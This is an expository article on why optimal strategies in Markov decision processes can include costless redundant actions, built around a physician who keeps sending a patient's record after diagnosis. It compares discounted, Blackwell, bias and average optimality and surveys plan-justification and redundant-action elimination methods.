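# Redundant but costless actions in planning agents: why optimality in Markov decision processes does not rule them out

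## Markov decision processes, purposes and the physician example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model for planning a series of actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. In one medical example, a physician X-rays a patient, makes a diagnosis and has nothing left to do in the case. He then sends the patient's medical record to an outside practice over and over. Few people would say that he does this to treat the patient. Yet if his situation is modeled as an MDP in which only treatment earns reward, it is optimal for him to keep sending the record forever, and equally optimal to stop.

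In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) set out to define exactly when an action is "for" a purpose. They found that ordinary optimality allows actions like the physician's, so they proposed a stricter kind of optimality. Their 2012 paper, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)*, kept the example and added a working program and a survey.

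### States, actions and discounted reward

An MDP has five parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1.

Time is divided into steps that continue forever. At each step the agent (the person or machine that plans with the model) observes the state, takes an action and receives the reward, and the state changes according to the probabilities. "Markov" means that the rewards and probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, trace the term "Markov decision process" to the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1957.

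The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward i steps from now counts for γ^i times its face value. With γ = 0.95, an agent is indifferent between one unit at the next step and 0.95 units now. When the rewards are money, the usual reason for discounting is inflation. Puterman and Chan also give a non-monetary interpretation, in which the process may end after every step with probability 1 − γ for reasons outside the agent's control, as when a predator kills a foraging animal. The expected undiscounted total of the rewards then equals the discounted total. Discounting also prevents the total from growing without limit, which could otherwise happen because the process never ends. If no single reward exceeds M, the discounted sum cannot exceed M/(1 − γ).

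A plan takes the form of a strategy, a rule σ that assigns one action to each state. The usual term is "policy", but Tschantz and colleagues reserve that word for privacy policies. A strategy of this kind depends only on the current state and does not randomise. In a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, some strategy of this kind does as well as any plan that uses the history or randomises.

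The value of a strategy in a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect when it starts there and follows the strategy from then on. One can compute it without adding up an infinite series, because the value today is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. This is the Bellman equation:

V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, σ(s)) · V(σ, s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. Two further quantities matter throughout what follows. V*(s) is the highest value that any strategy achieves from state s. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s, whatever a may be, and acting optimally ever after:

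Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′)

An agent does best from s by starting with an action whose Q* is highest, so V*(s) is the maximum of Q*(s, a) over all actions a. A strategy is optimal if in every state it picks an action that reaches this maximum.

Suppose someone owns a vending machine. Each period that she owns it, she can keep it, which earns 1 and leaves her in the same state, or sell it, which earns the sale price and takes her to the state "sold". In "sold", her only action is to do nothing, which earns 0 and changes nothing. Let γ be 0.9.

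"Sold" is worth 0, since no reward ever comes from it. Selling is therefore worth exactly the price. Keeping is worth 1 + 0.9 · V*(held), and if she keeps the machine for good she gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. What she should do depends on the price:

| Sale price | Q*(held, sell) | Q*(held, keep) | V*(held) | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 | 10 | keep |
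| 10 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 | 10 | keep or sell |
| 12 | 12 | 1 + 0.9 · 12 = 11.8 | 12 | sell |

At a price of 12 the owner should sell. The entry for keeping the machine is 11.8 because Q* is calculated as if she makes that mistake only once. She keeps the machine for one period, collects 1, and then sells it for 12, which is worth 10.8 to her now.

### More than one optimal strategy

At a price of 10, the two actions tie and both strategies are optimal. Some plans outside the simple class are optimal too. If she keeps the machine for three periods and then sells it, she gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 · 10 = 10. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss also gives 10.

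Nothing in the theory favours one of these over another. Puterman and Chan's condition for a best choice requires only that the action belong to the set of maximisers, which may have several members. In the Cambridge University Press textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems*, any whole strategy that attains the maximum over a fixed number of stages is likewise optimal. Tschantz and colleagues write that the agent selects one of the optimal strategies, but give no rule for the selection at that point.

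Ties between optimal strategies are harmless to the owner, who wants the money and loses none of it whichever one she follows. An optimal strategy is guaranteed to exist, and any one will do. Ties matter when someone uses the theory to infer a person's purpose from their actions. If acting for a purpose means following a strategy that is optimal for it, then every tied strategy qualifies, including ones that look absurd.

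### From privacy rules to reward functions

Tschantz and colleagues turned the theory round in this way for a practical reason, which is that many privacy rules restrict the purposes for which personal information may be used. When they wrote, the privacy rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) let health care providers use a patient's information only with the patient's authorisation or for listed purposes such as treatment and billing. Bank of America told its employees to access customer information for business purposes only. Tschantz and colleagues call a rule that allows an action only for a given purpose an exclusivity rule. A prohibitive rule forbids an action for one particular purpose but does not restrict other purposes. They give the example of Yahoo's statement that it did not use the content of stored e-mails for marketing.

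Applying either kind of rule requires some way to tell what an action was for. Earlier research had produced several methods for enforcing such rules by computer, but Tschantz and colleagues point out that all of them started with actions, or sequences of actions, already labeled with their purpose, and relied on intuition for the labels.

Their own answer is that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. A physician who orders a test that turns out to show nothing still ordered it to reach a diagnosis. Ordinary cases like this are why the obvious alternative, counting an action as being for treatment if it helped to treat the patient, fails.

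Thinking of purpose as planning shows why each part of an MDP is needed. The model must include chance because tests sometimes fail. It must include states because the same action can serve a purpose in one situation and be useless for it in another. For example, a practice that analyses only X-rays can do nothing with a record that does not yet contain one, so sending the record before taking the X-ray could not be for treatment. The model must also let a purpose be satisfied to different degrees, rather than just achieved or missed, because some diagnoses are better than others and there is always more marketing to do.

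Tschantz and colleagues represent a purpose p by a reward function, where r(s, a) measures how well action a serves p in state s. A person plans for p if he adopts a strategy that is optimal for the MDP with that reward function. The states, actions and probabilities describe the surroundings and stay the same whatever the person's purpose, so modeling a different purpose requires changing only the reward function.

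This rests on two assumptions, which the authors state. The first is that a single number can express how far an action serves a purpose. The second is that the expected discounted total expresses how far the purpose is served over time. The second assumption is stronger than it may seem, because it requires a discount factor and the idea of treatment does not determine what that factor should be. The authors require only that whoever builds the model select an appropriate one. This matters less here than it would elsewhere, since the problem with the physician's endless sending does not depend on which value between 0 and 1 is chosen.

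### The physician's options

In the full story, the physician works at a hospital and also owns a private practice that uses a new technique to find bone damage in X-ray images. After taking a patient's X-ray, he forwards the record to his own practice. He says he did this to reach a diagnosis, which would make it treatment and therefore permissible. But he also stands to profit from the referral, so an auditor, who checks past conduct against the rules, wants to know whether his explanation can be true.

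The auditor's model has six states. The reward is for treatment, and only a diagnosis earns any:

| State | Situation | Action and its reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | No X-ray yet | take an X-ray: 0 | s2 (probability 0.9) or s4 (0.1) |
| s2 | The X-ray is enough for a diagnosis | diagnose: 12 | s6 |
| s2 | The same | send the record: 0 | s3 |
| s3 | As in s2, but the record has gone out | diagnose: 12 | s6 |
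| s4 | The X-ray alone is not enough | send the record: 0 | s5 (0.8) or s6 (0.2) |
| s5 | The practice's test has worked | diagnose: 12 | s6 |
| s6 | End of the case | any action: 0 | s6 |

An action that the table does not list for a state earns 0 and leaves the state unchanged. The physician can make the diagnosis himself in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth he has to send the record out, and the practice's test then succeeds four times in five. When it fails, the case still ends in s6, but without a diagnosis. State s3 represents the case where the physician sends the record although he could already make the diagnosis. Sending it has no medical benefit, because Tschantz and colleagues assume for simplicity that every diagnosis is worth 12 and that a second opinion does not improve it. An auditor who thought that second opinions helped would need a different model.

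The same six states would also work if the purpose were profit. The authors assign a reward of 9 to each sending from s2 or s4 and 0 to everything else.

An MDP runs forever and the agent must act at every step, so the model described so far cannot express that the physician has finished. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called stop (N, for "nothing", in the 2011 version). Stop is available in every state, earns 0 and always leaves the state unchanged. Since a strategy always takes the same action in the same state, an agent that stops once will be in the same state at the next step and stop again. Stopping is therefore permanent, and the agent keeps whatever reward it has collected up to then. Strictly, stop belongs only in states where a person really could stop, and they note that it could be restricted to those states with a slightly more complicated definition.

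With the stop action available, a physician who does what he should takes the X-ray in s1, sends the record in s4, diagnoses in s2, s3 and s5, and stops in s6. The physician who keeps sending follows the same strategy except in s6, where he sends instead of stopping. In s6, both actions have a reward of 0 and return to s6 with certainty. In a real hospital, the two actions would differ because a patient's record leaves the building each time he sends, but the reward function scores only treatment, which is the same either way.

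## Why discounting penalises delay but not actions after the last reward

The physician's endless sending is optimal only because it happens in s6, where he has no reward left to gain. If he sent the record needlessly before the diagnosis, he would delay the diagnosis, and discounting reduces a reward for each step of delay. Tschantz and colleagues give this explanation. Algebra makes it exact and gives the size of the penalty at each point in a plan.

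### The cost of a needless step

Suppose an agent is about to follow a plan worth V. Before starting, it takes k actions that earn 0 and leave its prospects as they were. Every reward in the plan now arrives k steps later and counts for γ^k times as much, so the plan is worth γ^k · V. The agent has lost

V − γ^k · V = (1 − γ^k) · V

With γ = 0.9, one needless step reduces V by 10%, two by 19% and ten by 65%. If we interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each step, then the fraction lost to k extra steps, 1 − γ^k, is the probability that the process ends during those steps, before the agent has collected anything.

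The effect of a needless step depends on the sign of V:

- If V is positive, the agent loses by the delay, so a plan that contains it is not optimal.
- If V is zero, the agent loses nothing, however large k is.
- If V is negative, the agent gains. Someone who must pay 100 within three steps does best to wait, because a payment three steps away costs only 72.9 in present terms.

The negative case cannot arise for an agent that plans optimally in the physician's model. The physician can stop in any state and get 0, so V* is never below 0.

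The formula covers only actions that leave the agent's prospects unchanged. Taking the X-ray also earns 0, but it moves the physician towards a diagnosis, as does sending the record from s4. The formula also assumes that the agent could have used the step to make progress, because an action taken during an unavoidable wait does not delay the reward.

With γ = 0.9, the penalty for one idle step in each of the physician's states works out as follows:

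| State | V* | Cost of one idle step |
|---|---|---|
| s1 (no X-ray yet) | 10.50 | 1.05 |
| s2, s3, s5 (diagnosis available) | 12 | 1.20 |
| s4 (X-ray not enough) | 8.64 | 0.86 |
| s6 (end of the case) | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for delay is largest when the diagnosis is one action away and disappears when the case is over, with no threshold in between. If the physician had one last task worth 0.1, such as filing a note, postponing it by a step would lower his return by only 0.01, but a strict maximiser would still avoid the delay.

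State s6 includes the patients for whom the practice's test failed. No diagnosis is possible for them in this model, so sending the record again does not reduce the agent's return here either. Redundant actions do not reduce the return once no further reward is obtainable, whether or not the agent has achieved its purpose.

### The physician's three strategies

Tschantz and colleagues compare three strategies, which differ only in when the physician sends the record:

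- The efficient strategy sends it only from s4 and stops in s6.
- The delaying strategy also sends it from s2, where he could already make the diagnosis.
- The trailing strategy is the efficient one except that he sends the record for ever in s6.

The value of the efficient strategy is easiest to find by working backwards. A diagnosis is worth 12 in s2 and s5. In s4 the physician must first send the record, and the test succeeds with probability 0.8, so s4 is worth γ · 0.8 · 12 = 9.6γ. Taking the X-ray in s1 leads to s2 with probability 0.9 and to s4 with probability 0.1, which gives

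γ · (0.9 · 12 + 0.1 · 9.6γ) = 10.8γ + 0.96γ²

With γ = 0.9 this is 9.72 + 0.78 = 10.50.

Under the delaying strategy, the diagnosis he could have made in s2 comes one step later. The 10.8γ becomes 10.8γ², so the total is 11.76γ², or 9.53, and he loses 0.97. This agrees with the loss formula. The delay loses him 1.2 in s2, he reaches s2 with probability 0.9, and discounting back to s1 multiplies the loss by another 0.9.

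Under the trailing strategy, only the value of s6 could differ, and it is still 0 because sending from there never earns a reward. The strategy is therefore worth 10.50 from s1, the same as the efficient one.

Changing the discount factor changes the size of the loss from delaying but not the ranking of the strategies. The efficient strategy's return exceeds the delaying strategy's by 10.8γ(1 − γ), which is positive for every γ between 0 and 1. The efficient and trailing strategies have the same return for every γ.

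### Identical rewards

The tie between the efficient and trailing strategies does not depend on the way discounting weights time. The two strategies produce the same rewards at the same steps with the same probabilities:

| Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3, 4, … | Efficient | Delaying | Trailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 12, 0, 0, … | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0, 0, 12, 0, … | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

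Any criterion that depends only on the rewards must give the efficient and trailing strategies the same score, because its input is the same for both. Puterman and Chan describe a general form of such criteria, in which a decision maker assigns a utility to each whole sequence of rewards and compares plans by their expected utility. The discounted sum is one such utility. Another might penalise risk, for a physician who particularly wants to avoid the 2% chance of no diagnosis, and another might discount steeply at first and slowly later. None of these utilities can distinguish the two strategies, and neither can a reward-based criterion outside expected utility, such as ranking plans by their worst outcome.

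The delaying strategy produces a different distribution over reward sequences, so a criterion based on rewards may, but need not, distinguish it from the efficient strategy. To exclude the trailing strategy, a modeler has to change the rewards, for instance by subtracting reward at each step, or add a condition on the actions.

### Discount factors close to 1

Some ties in a discounted MDP hold only at a particular discount factor. The owner of the vending machine was indifferent between keeping it and selling it for 10 because γ was 0.9. Keeping the machine forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is less than 10 when γ is below 0.9 and more when γ is above 0.9.

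A stricter criterion, Blackwell optimality, removes accidental ties like this one. A strategy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, trace the criterion to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell and call it perhaps the most selective one for MDPs. If it could exclude trailing actions, no other fix would be needed.

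When an MDP has finitely many states and actions, some strategy is optimal for every discount factor γ below 1 that is close enough to 1. Such a strategy is called Blackwell-optimal, and Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof that one exists. The Bellman equations for a fixed strategy are linear in the values of the states, with γ in the coefficients, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two strategies' values at a state is also such a ratio, so it is 0 either for every γ or for only finitely many. Since there are finitely many strategies and states, there is a discount factor below 1 beyond which none of these differences changes sign. A strategy that is optimal for one γ between that point and 1 is therefore optimal for every γ between them.

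*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) states that the discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal rule. For the vending machine at a price of 10, selling is optimal when the discount factor is below 0.9 and keeping the machine is optimal when it is above 0.9, so keeping it is the Blackwell-optimal choice.

The physician's tie falls under the other case of the proof, because the efficient and trailing strategies have equal value for every γ, and both are Blackwell optimal. The delaying strategy is not, because its value is lower by 10.8γ(1 − γ), which stays positive however close γ is to 1.

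Machine learning researchers have made practical use of this pressure against delay. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A correct answer earned 1, and everything else earned 0 apart from some rewards for formatting. Without discounting, a long correct response earns as much as a short one. With γ slightly below 1, the value of a strategy is approximately

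p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

where p is the probability of success and L is the average number of steps to success in the cases that succeed. When γ is close enough to 1, a higher p outweighs any difference in L, and L decides between strategies with the same p. In tests on mathematics problems, discounting shortened the responses substantially while accuracy matched that of undiscounted training.

The same approximation applies to the physician, with a reward of 12 instead of 1. All three strategies have p = 0.98. L is 3 for the delaying strategy and about 2.08 for the other two, because L excludes anything that happens after success. Ayoub and colleagues did not need to include what happens after success, because in their model the reward comes with the action that ends the response. Every unnecessary word therefore comes before the reward and delays it.

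### Total and average reward

Removing the discount factor makes the problem worse. Under undiscounted total reward, γ is 1, so the loss (1 − γ^k) · V is 0 for every finite k. All three of the physician's strategies are then worth 10.8 + 0.96 = 11.76, regardless of when he makes the diagnosis, provided he eventually makes it.

A university exercise sheet, *Exercises 06*, describes a robot that must escape a maze. The robot earns 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and it is set up to maximise the undiscounted total reward over each run. After some training, it shows no improvement at escaping. Every run that ends in an escape totals 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner.

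Without discounting, the total reward penalises a delay that never ends, but the usual test for an optimal action, whether it maximises Q*, can miss it. In s5, diagnosing is worth 12. An idle action that leaves the physician in s5 is also worth 12, because it earns 0 now and he can still diagnose afterwards. Both actions therefore maximise Q*. But a strategy that picks the idle action in s5 picks it again at every later step, so he never earns anything. With γ = 0.9, the idle action is worth only 10.8 and no longer maximises Q*.

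Long-run average reward is even more permissive. It is the total reward over the first N steps divided by N, as N grows without limit. The physician earns at most 12 in the whole case, so his average is 0 whatever he does. By this measure, a physician who never takes the X-ray does as well as one who makes the diagnosis. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that, in general, reward collected in finite time does not affect the average.

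Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call the average criterion "underselective". In one of their examples, an agent chooses to earn either 100 or 1 at the first step, then earns 1 at every later step. The average is 1 either way, so the criterion ranks the two choices equally even though one earns 99 more. They also describe a warehouse manager who could follow any ordering rule for any finite time, then switch to the best one and still achieve the optimal average cost.

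Their remedy is to choose, among the strategies with the best long-run average reward, one with the highest bias. Bias is the sum of the differences between the rewards and that average. In the example, this rule selects the 100. When every strategy ends in a single absorbing state (one that the process never leaves), bias is the expected total reward before that state. For the physician this is 11.76 under all three strategies, so they also tie on bias.

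Average reward and bias are the first two in a series of increasingly strict criteria that leads to Blackwell optimality. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) numbers them n = −1 for average reward, n = 0 for bias, and so on, with n = ∞ for Blackwell optimality. A strategy meets criterion n if its shortfall against each rival, divided by (1 − γ)^n, is not positive in the limit as γ approaches 1.

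The delaying strategy's shortfall of 10.8γ(1 − γ) vanishes at n = −1 and n = 0. At n = 1, dividing by 1 − γ leaves 10.8γ, which approaches 10.8 as γ approaches 1, so the strategy fails. The trailing strategy's shortfall is 0 before the division, so it stays 0 for every n.

An approximate calculation may also miss a small shortfall. With γ = 0.999999, the delaying strategy falls short by only about 0.00001. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) therefore recommends a discount factor high enough for Blackwell optimality but not so close to 1 that finite precision makes discounting act like the less selective average and bias criteria.

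The criteria compare as follows, where V is the discounted value of what is still to come:

| Criterion | Needless step before a reward | Action after the last reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward, γ between 0 and 1 | costs (1 − γ) · V | free |
| Blackwell optimality | excluded if V stays positive as γ nears 1 | free |
| Undiscounted total reward | free if the delay is finite | free |
| Bias | costs one step's average reward, which is 0 for the physician | free |
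| Long-run average reward | free if the delay is finite | free |

### Purposes that are never completed

An open-ended purpose such as marketing may have no last reward, in which case no action can come after it. Suppose that a firm receives a reward of 1 for each step of marketing and can continue for ever. With γ = 0.9, V* is 10 in every state, and an idle step lowers the return from that point by 1. Costless actions that waste a step are therefore never optimal, and neither is stopping, which is worth 0.

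The choice of criterion still matters for such a purpose. The undiscounted total is infinite for any firm that keeps marketing, even one that idles every other step, so it cannot be used to rank these firms. The average reward per step is half as high for a firm that idles every other step as for one that never idles, but any finite number of idle steps leaves the average unchanged.

If the returns to marketing diminish, the penalty for idling shrinks with them. Suppose the first mailing earns 1 and each later one earns half as much as the one before. With γ = 0.9, the whole series is worth about 1.82 at the start, and an idle step lowers that value by 0.18. After ten mailings, the remaining ones are worth less than 0.002 in total, and an idle step lowers that value by less than 0.0002. The penalty never reaches 0, but an observer whose estimates of the rewards are slightly wrong could not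 rely on it.

Whether a purpose has an end also depends on how much the model includes. The auditor's model covers one patient. Suppose instead that the physician could call in the next patient from s6, without penalty, and begin again in s1. With γ = 0.9 and an endless supply of patients like the first, s6 would be worth about 34.1 rather than 0. Sending the finished record once more would delay the next patient by one step and lose about 3.4 in value, so the trailing strategy would no longer be optimal.

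## What makes an action redundant

Sending a record after the case has ended is plainly redundant, because nothing in the case depends on it. Other actions are harder to classify, such as consulting one of two equally good specialists or trying a test that then fails. A definition of redundancy has to handle these cases, or an auditor who relies on it will accuse physicians who did nothing wrong.

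### Necessity

The simplest proposal is that an action is for a purpose only if the purpose cannot be achieved without it. Suppose a physician cannot reach a diagnosis from the X-ray himself, but either of two specialists could. Sending the record to either one is unnecessary, because he could send it to the other. Neither choice would therefore count as being for diagnosis, although he has to make one of them. Under a rule that records may leave the hospital only for treatment, he could comply only by leaving the patient undiagnosed. Tschantz and colleagues reject this proposal because of a similar case, in which the physician must either consult a specialist or take an MRI scan.

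Whether an action is necessary also depends on options the physician does not use. If there is only one specialist in town, sending her the record is necessary. If a second specialist opens a practice, sending the record to the first is no longer necessary, even though the physician still does it for the same reason.

### Deleting an action from a fixed sequence

Tschantz and colleagues use a weaker condition. An action in a sequence that achieves the goal is redundant if the sequence would still achieve the goal with that action deleted and the others unchanged. Otherwise, it is non-redundant. The unused specialist no longer affects whether sending the record was redundant. The physician never wrote to her, so without sending the record to the first specialist, he would have no diagnosis. If the X-ray had already shown him the problem, he would have the diagnosis without sending the record,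 and sending it would be redundant.

Many purposes can be achieved to different degrees, so in the general version, an action is non-redundant if deleting it would mean the purpose is achieved less well. For example, a second opinion is non-redundant when it improves the diagnosis, even if the physician could have made a diagnosis without it.

The idea comes from work on causation. In a well-known version, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965, *Causes and Conditions*) considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for the fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Together, the three conditions were sufficient, but the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler would not have been enough without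 the short circuit.

Mackie calls such a factor an inus condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. A is an inus condition of a result P if, for some X and Y, P occurs exactly when

(A and X) or Y

and neither A nor X is sufficient for P by itself. Here A is the short circuit, X is the other two factors, and Y covers all the other ways in which a fire could start.

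Mackie notes that even "necessary part" can be too strong, because some other factor K might combine with X to give the same result. He therefore calls A a nonredundant part, a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Scriven. In the case of the two specialists, A is sending the record to the first, K is sending it to the second, and X is everything else that a diagnosis requires.

Now suppose that the physician sends the record to both specialists and both reach the diagnosis. The physician could have omitted either sending, but not both, and still obtained the diagnosis. On Mackie's basic account, A caused P only if no sufficient condition for P that lacked A was also present. Each sending was part of a sufficient condition that lacked the other, so neither caused the diagnosis. A similar difficulty arises in Mackie's 1974 book, where he explains a cause as something without which the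 effect would not have occurred in the circumstances. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* lists cases with more than one sufficient cause among the problems he acknowledges.

The X-ray is different, because both specialists relied on it. Mackie describes a cricket match with the same structure. A wicket-keeper is injured and cannot bat, and his substitute drops a catch that the wicket-keeper would have taken. Either misfortune would have lost the match by itself, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury was necessary because it led to both.

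According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), theories that define causes by regularities have increasingly fallen out of use since David Lewis proposed a counterfactual analysis in 1973. The deletion test does not depend on which theory of causation is right. The auditor's model already gives the possible results of every action in every state, so he can use it to work out where a shortened sequence would lead.

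### Actions that can only go together

Deleting one action at a time misses actions that are redundant only as a group. Suppose an X-ray machine works only when the door of the room is closed. The door starts closed, and a technician opens it and closes it again without anyone passing through. If we delete only the opening, the technician cannot close the door, because it is already closed. If we delete only the closing, the machine will not work. Neither action is redundant by the single-deletion test, but the technician could have left out both.

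This difficulty does not arise for Mackie's conditions. *Causal Minimality in the Boolean Approach to Causal Inference* states his requirement for groups of factors, so that no smaller set of them may be sufficient. But checking the factors one at a time gives the same answer, because adding a factor to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If several factors could be removed together, any one of them could also be removed alone. Plans do not have this property, since a plan that works without touching the door stops working if we add only the action that opens it.

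Researchers in automated planning have studied such cases since the early 1990s. In classical planning, actions have preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can carry them out, and effects that involve no chance. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, define several standards for a plan, from weakest to strongest:

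- **Backward justification:** every action supplies a fact that the goal or another justified action uses.
- **Well-justification:** no single action can go.
- **Greedy justification:** no action can go even if we also remove the actions that its absence makes impossible.
- **Perfect justification:** no group of actions can go.

In one example, someone pours hot water from a kettle into a cup and then puts the cup in a microwave. The microwaving is backward justified because it is the last step that makes the water hot, even though the water was already hot.

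If the water starts cold, a plan might be to boil it in the kettle, pour it into the cup and microwave the cup. We can remove either the boiling or the microwaving, but not both, so the plan is not well-justified.

A third plan is to fill a cup, empty it, fill it again and microwave it. No single step can be removed, since a full cup cannot be filled and microwaving an empty one does not achieve the goal. But the plan still works without the first filling and the emptying, or without the emptying and the second filling, so it is well-justified but not perfectly justified.

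In the last two plans, there may be no single set of redundant actions. Boiling and microwaving are each redundant given the other. We can still say whether a plan contains any removable actions, and whether we can remove a particular group of them.

### Finding removable actions

Planning programs that accept any workable plan often leave unnecessary actions in it. Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, remove many of them with a method that tries each action in turn, starting from the beginning:

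1. Delete the action provisionally.
2. Go through the rest of the plan and delete every action whose preconditions no longer hold.
3. If the remaining plan still reaches the goal, keep it. Otherwise, restore the deleted actions.

This method removes the unnecessary opening and closing of the door. The door can't be closed if it was never opened, so step 2 deletes the closing too. If a plan contains two independent ways of achieving the same thing, the method removes the earlier one because it tries that one first. For a plan of n actions with at most p preconditions each, the running time grows in proportion to n² · p.

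Nakhost and Müller also give a plan on which the method fails. Facts p and q are true at the start, and the goal is to have p, q and r. The plan has four actions:

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | k | p |
| 2 | nothing | p | q |
| 3 | nothing | r | nothing |
| 4 | k | q | nothing |

Only action 3 is necessary. When the method deletes action 1, it also deletes action 4, which needs k. Action 2 has no preconditions, so it stays, but it makes q false and nothing now restores q. The method therefore puts actions 1 and 4 back. Its other attempts also fail, so it removes nothing, although actions 1, 2 and 4 could be removed together.

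A method that always finds the lowest-cost reduction would probably be slow on some plans. Nakhost and Müller prove that deciding whether a plan can be reduced to a given cost is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses planning tasks in which actions never make a fact false. Finding the shortest plan for such a task is already known to be NP-hard, but it is easy to build a long plan that contains a shortest one by listing every action that could be possible at each stage. A fast method for finding the lowest-cost reduction of the long plan would therefore also find the shortest plan quickly. Since no action in these tasks undoes anything, cases like the door cannot arise, and the difficulty comes from choosing between alternative ways of reaching the goal.

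Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2023), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning*, describe finding and eliminating the redundant set with the highest total cost as NP-complete, citing earlier work for the complexity results. They turn the task into a new planning problem. At each position in the original plan, the new plan either keeps the action or skips it at no cost, and a counter preserves the order. They adjust the costs so that skipping a zero-cost action also lowers the total. An optimal solution to the new problem is then a lowest-cost reduction of the original plan.

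To save time, the method first identifies some actions that no reduction can leave out. If only one action in the plan achieves some part of the goal, that action has to stay. If only one earlier action supplies a fact it needs, that earlier action has to stay too, and so on back through the plan.

They tested the method on 700 planning tasks, with plans that leading planners had produced for problems from the 2014 and 2018 International Planning Competitions. Removing actions made 283 of the plans cheaper, by a geometric mean of 5.4%. The results varied widely between types of problem:

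| Problem type | Plans | Plans made cheaper | Mean saving in those plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking | 47 | 14 | 14.3% |
| Barman | 57 | 47 | 7.8% |
| Transport | 53 | 43 | 3.8% |
| Visitall | 60 | 17 | 0.5% |
| Openstacks | 53 | 0 | none |
| All 17 types | 700 | 283 | 5.4% |

The planners searched only for plans that would reach the goals in these problems, so the unnecessary actions came from imperfect planning and not from some further goal.

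The best version of the method with a simple search heuristic solved 687 of the 700 tasks within 30 minutes each, the same number as an earlier method that translates the task into logical constraints. It was faster than the earlier method on 663 tasks and slower on 21, but it took longer in total on the tasks that all the methods solved, at 1,203 seconds against 845. The longer total is due to one problem type, Termes, where some plans have more than 2,000 actions, of which the preliminary step could identify only five as indispensable. Without Termes, the new method took about 226 seconds and the earlier one about 477.

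### Plans that depend on chance

When the private practice's test fails, there is no diagnosis whether or not the physician sent the record, so judged by the outcome, sending it was redundant. But a failed attempt can still be for a purpose, so Tschantz and colleagues require only that the purpose had some chance of being achieved and that the physician was trying to maximise its expected satisfaction. With a discount factor of 0.9, state s4 is worth 8.64 if he sends the record and 0 if he attempts a diagnosis immediately, so by this standard sending the record is non-redundant whether or not the test works.

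Chance also makes it unclear what deleting an action means. Removing an action from a sequence leaves a shorter sequence, but a strategy assigns an action to every state, so removing one leaves the agent with no instruction for that state. Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati (2023), in *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies*, point out that the rest of the strategy may also depend on the state change the action causes. If the physician does not take an X-ray in s1, he never reaches the states for which he planned his next steps.

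They take every course of events that leads from the state in question to the goal under the strategy, write down its sequence of actions, and delete the action being tested. The action is required if none of the shortened sequences can be carried out successfully.

In one example, a plan for getting to work on time begins with an order for doughnuts. The baker may supply either of two kinds. One of the office's security guards accepts the first kind as a bribe, and the other accepts the second kind together with a cup of coffee. A bribed guard lets the driver use an executive parking space. The doughnut order is required because every route to the office depends on bribing a guard.

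Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is extremely strong. It excludes precautions, which are useful only if things go badly. Suppose the physician must decide whether to send the record before he knows whether the X-ray is enough for a diagnosis. If he always sends it, 98% of his patients receive a diagnosis, compared with 90% if he never does. Yet sending it is not required in their sense, because most of those patients would have been diagnosed without it. Expected value is a better test. Sending the record takes an extra step, but it increases the expected discounted reward for any discount factor above about 0.92.

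Taken literally, the definition also has the odd result that any action counts as required when the goal is out of reach. After the practice's test has failed, no course of events leads to a diagnosis, so it is trivially true that every successful course of events depends on whatever the physician does next. His endless sending therefore counts as required.

Sreedharan and colleagues applied their test to strategies from an automatic planner for 61 problems of five types. On average, between 75% and 100% of the state-action pairs were required, depending on the type. The remainder may include useful precautions, and it leaves out pairs of actions that could only be removed together, so it does not directly measure waste.

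### Replacing an action with waiting

When we delete an action from a classical plan, each later action moves one step earlier. This can give the wrong answer about whether the deleted action was redundant if something else is happening at the same time. Suppose the practice needs two steps to return its result, and the physician spends the second step sending the same record again. If we delete the second sending, he tries to make the diagnosis before the result arrives. The second sending then appears non-redundant, although it only filled the time.

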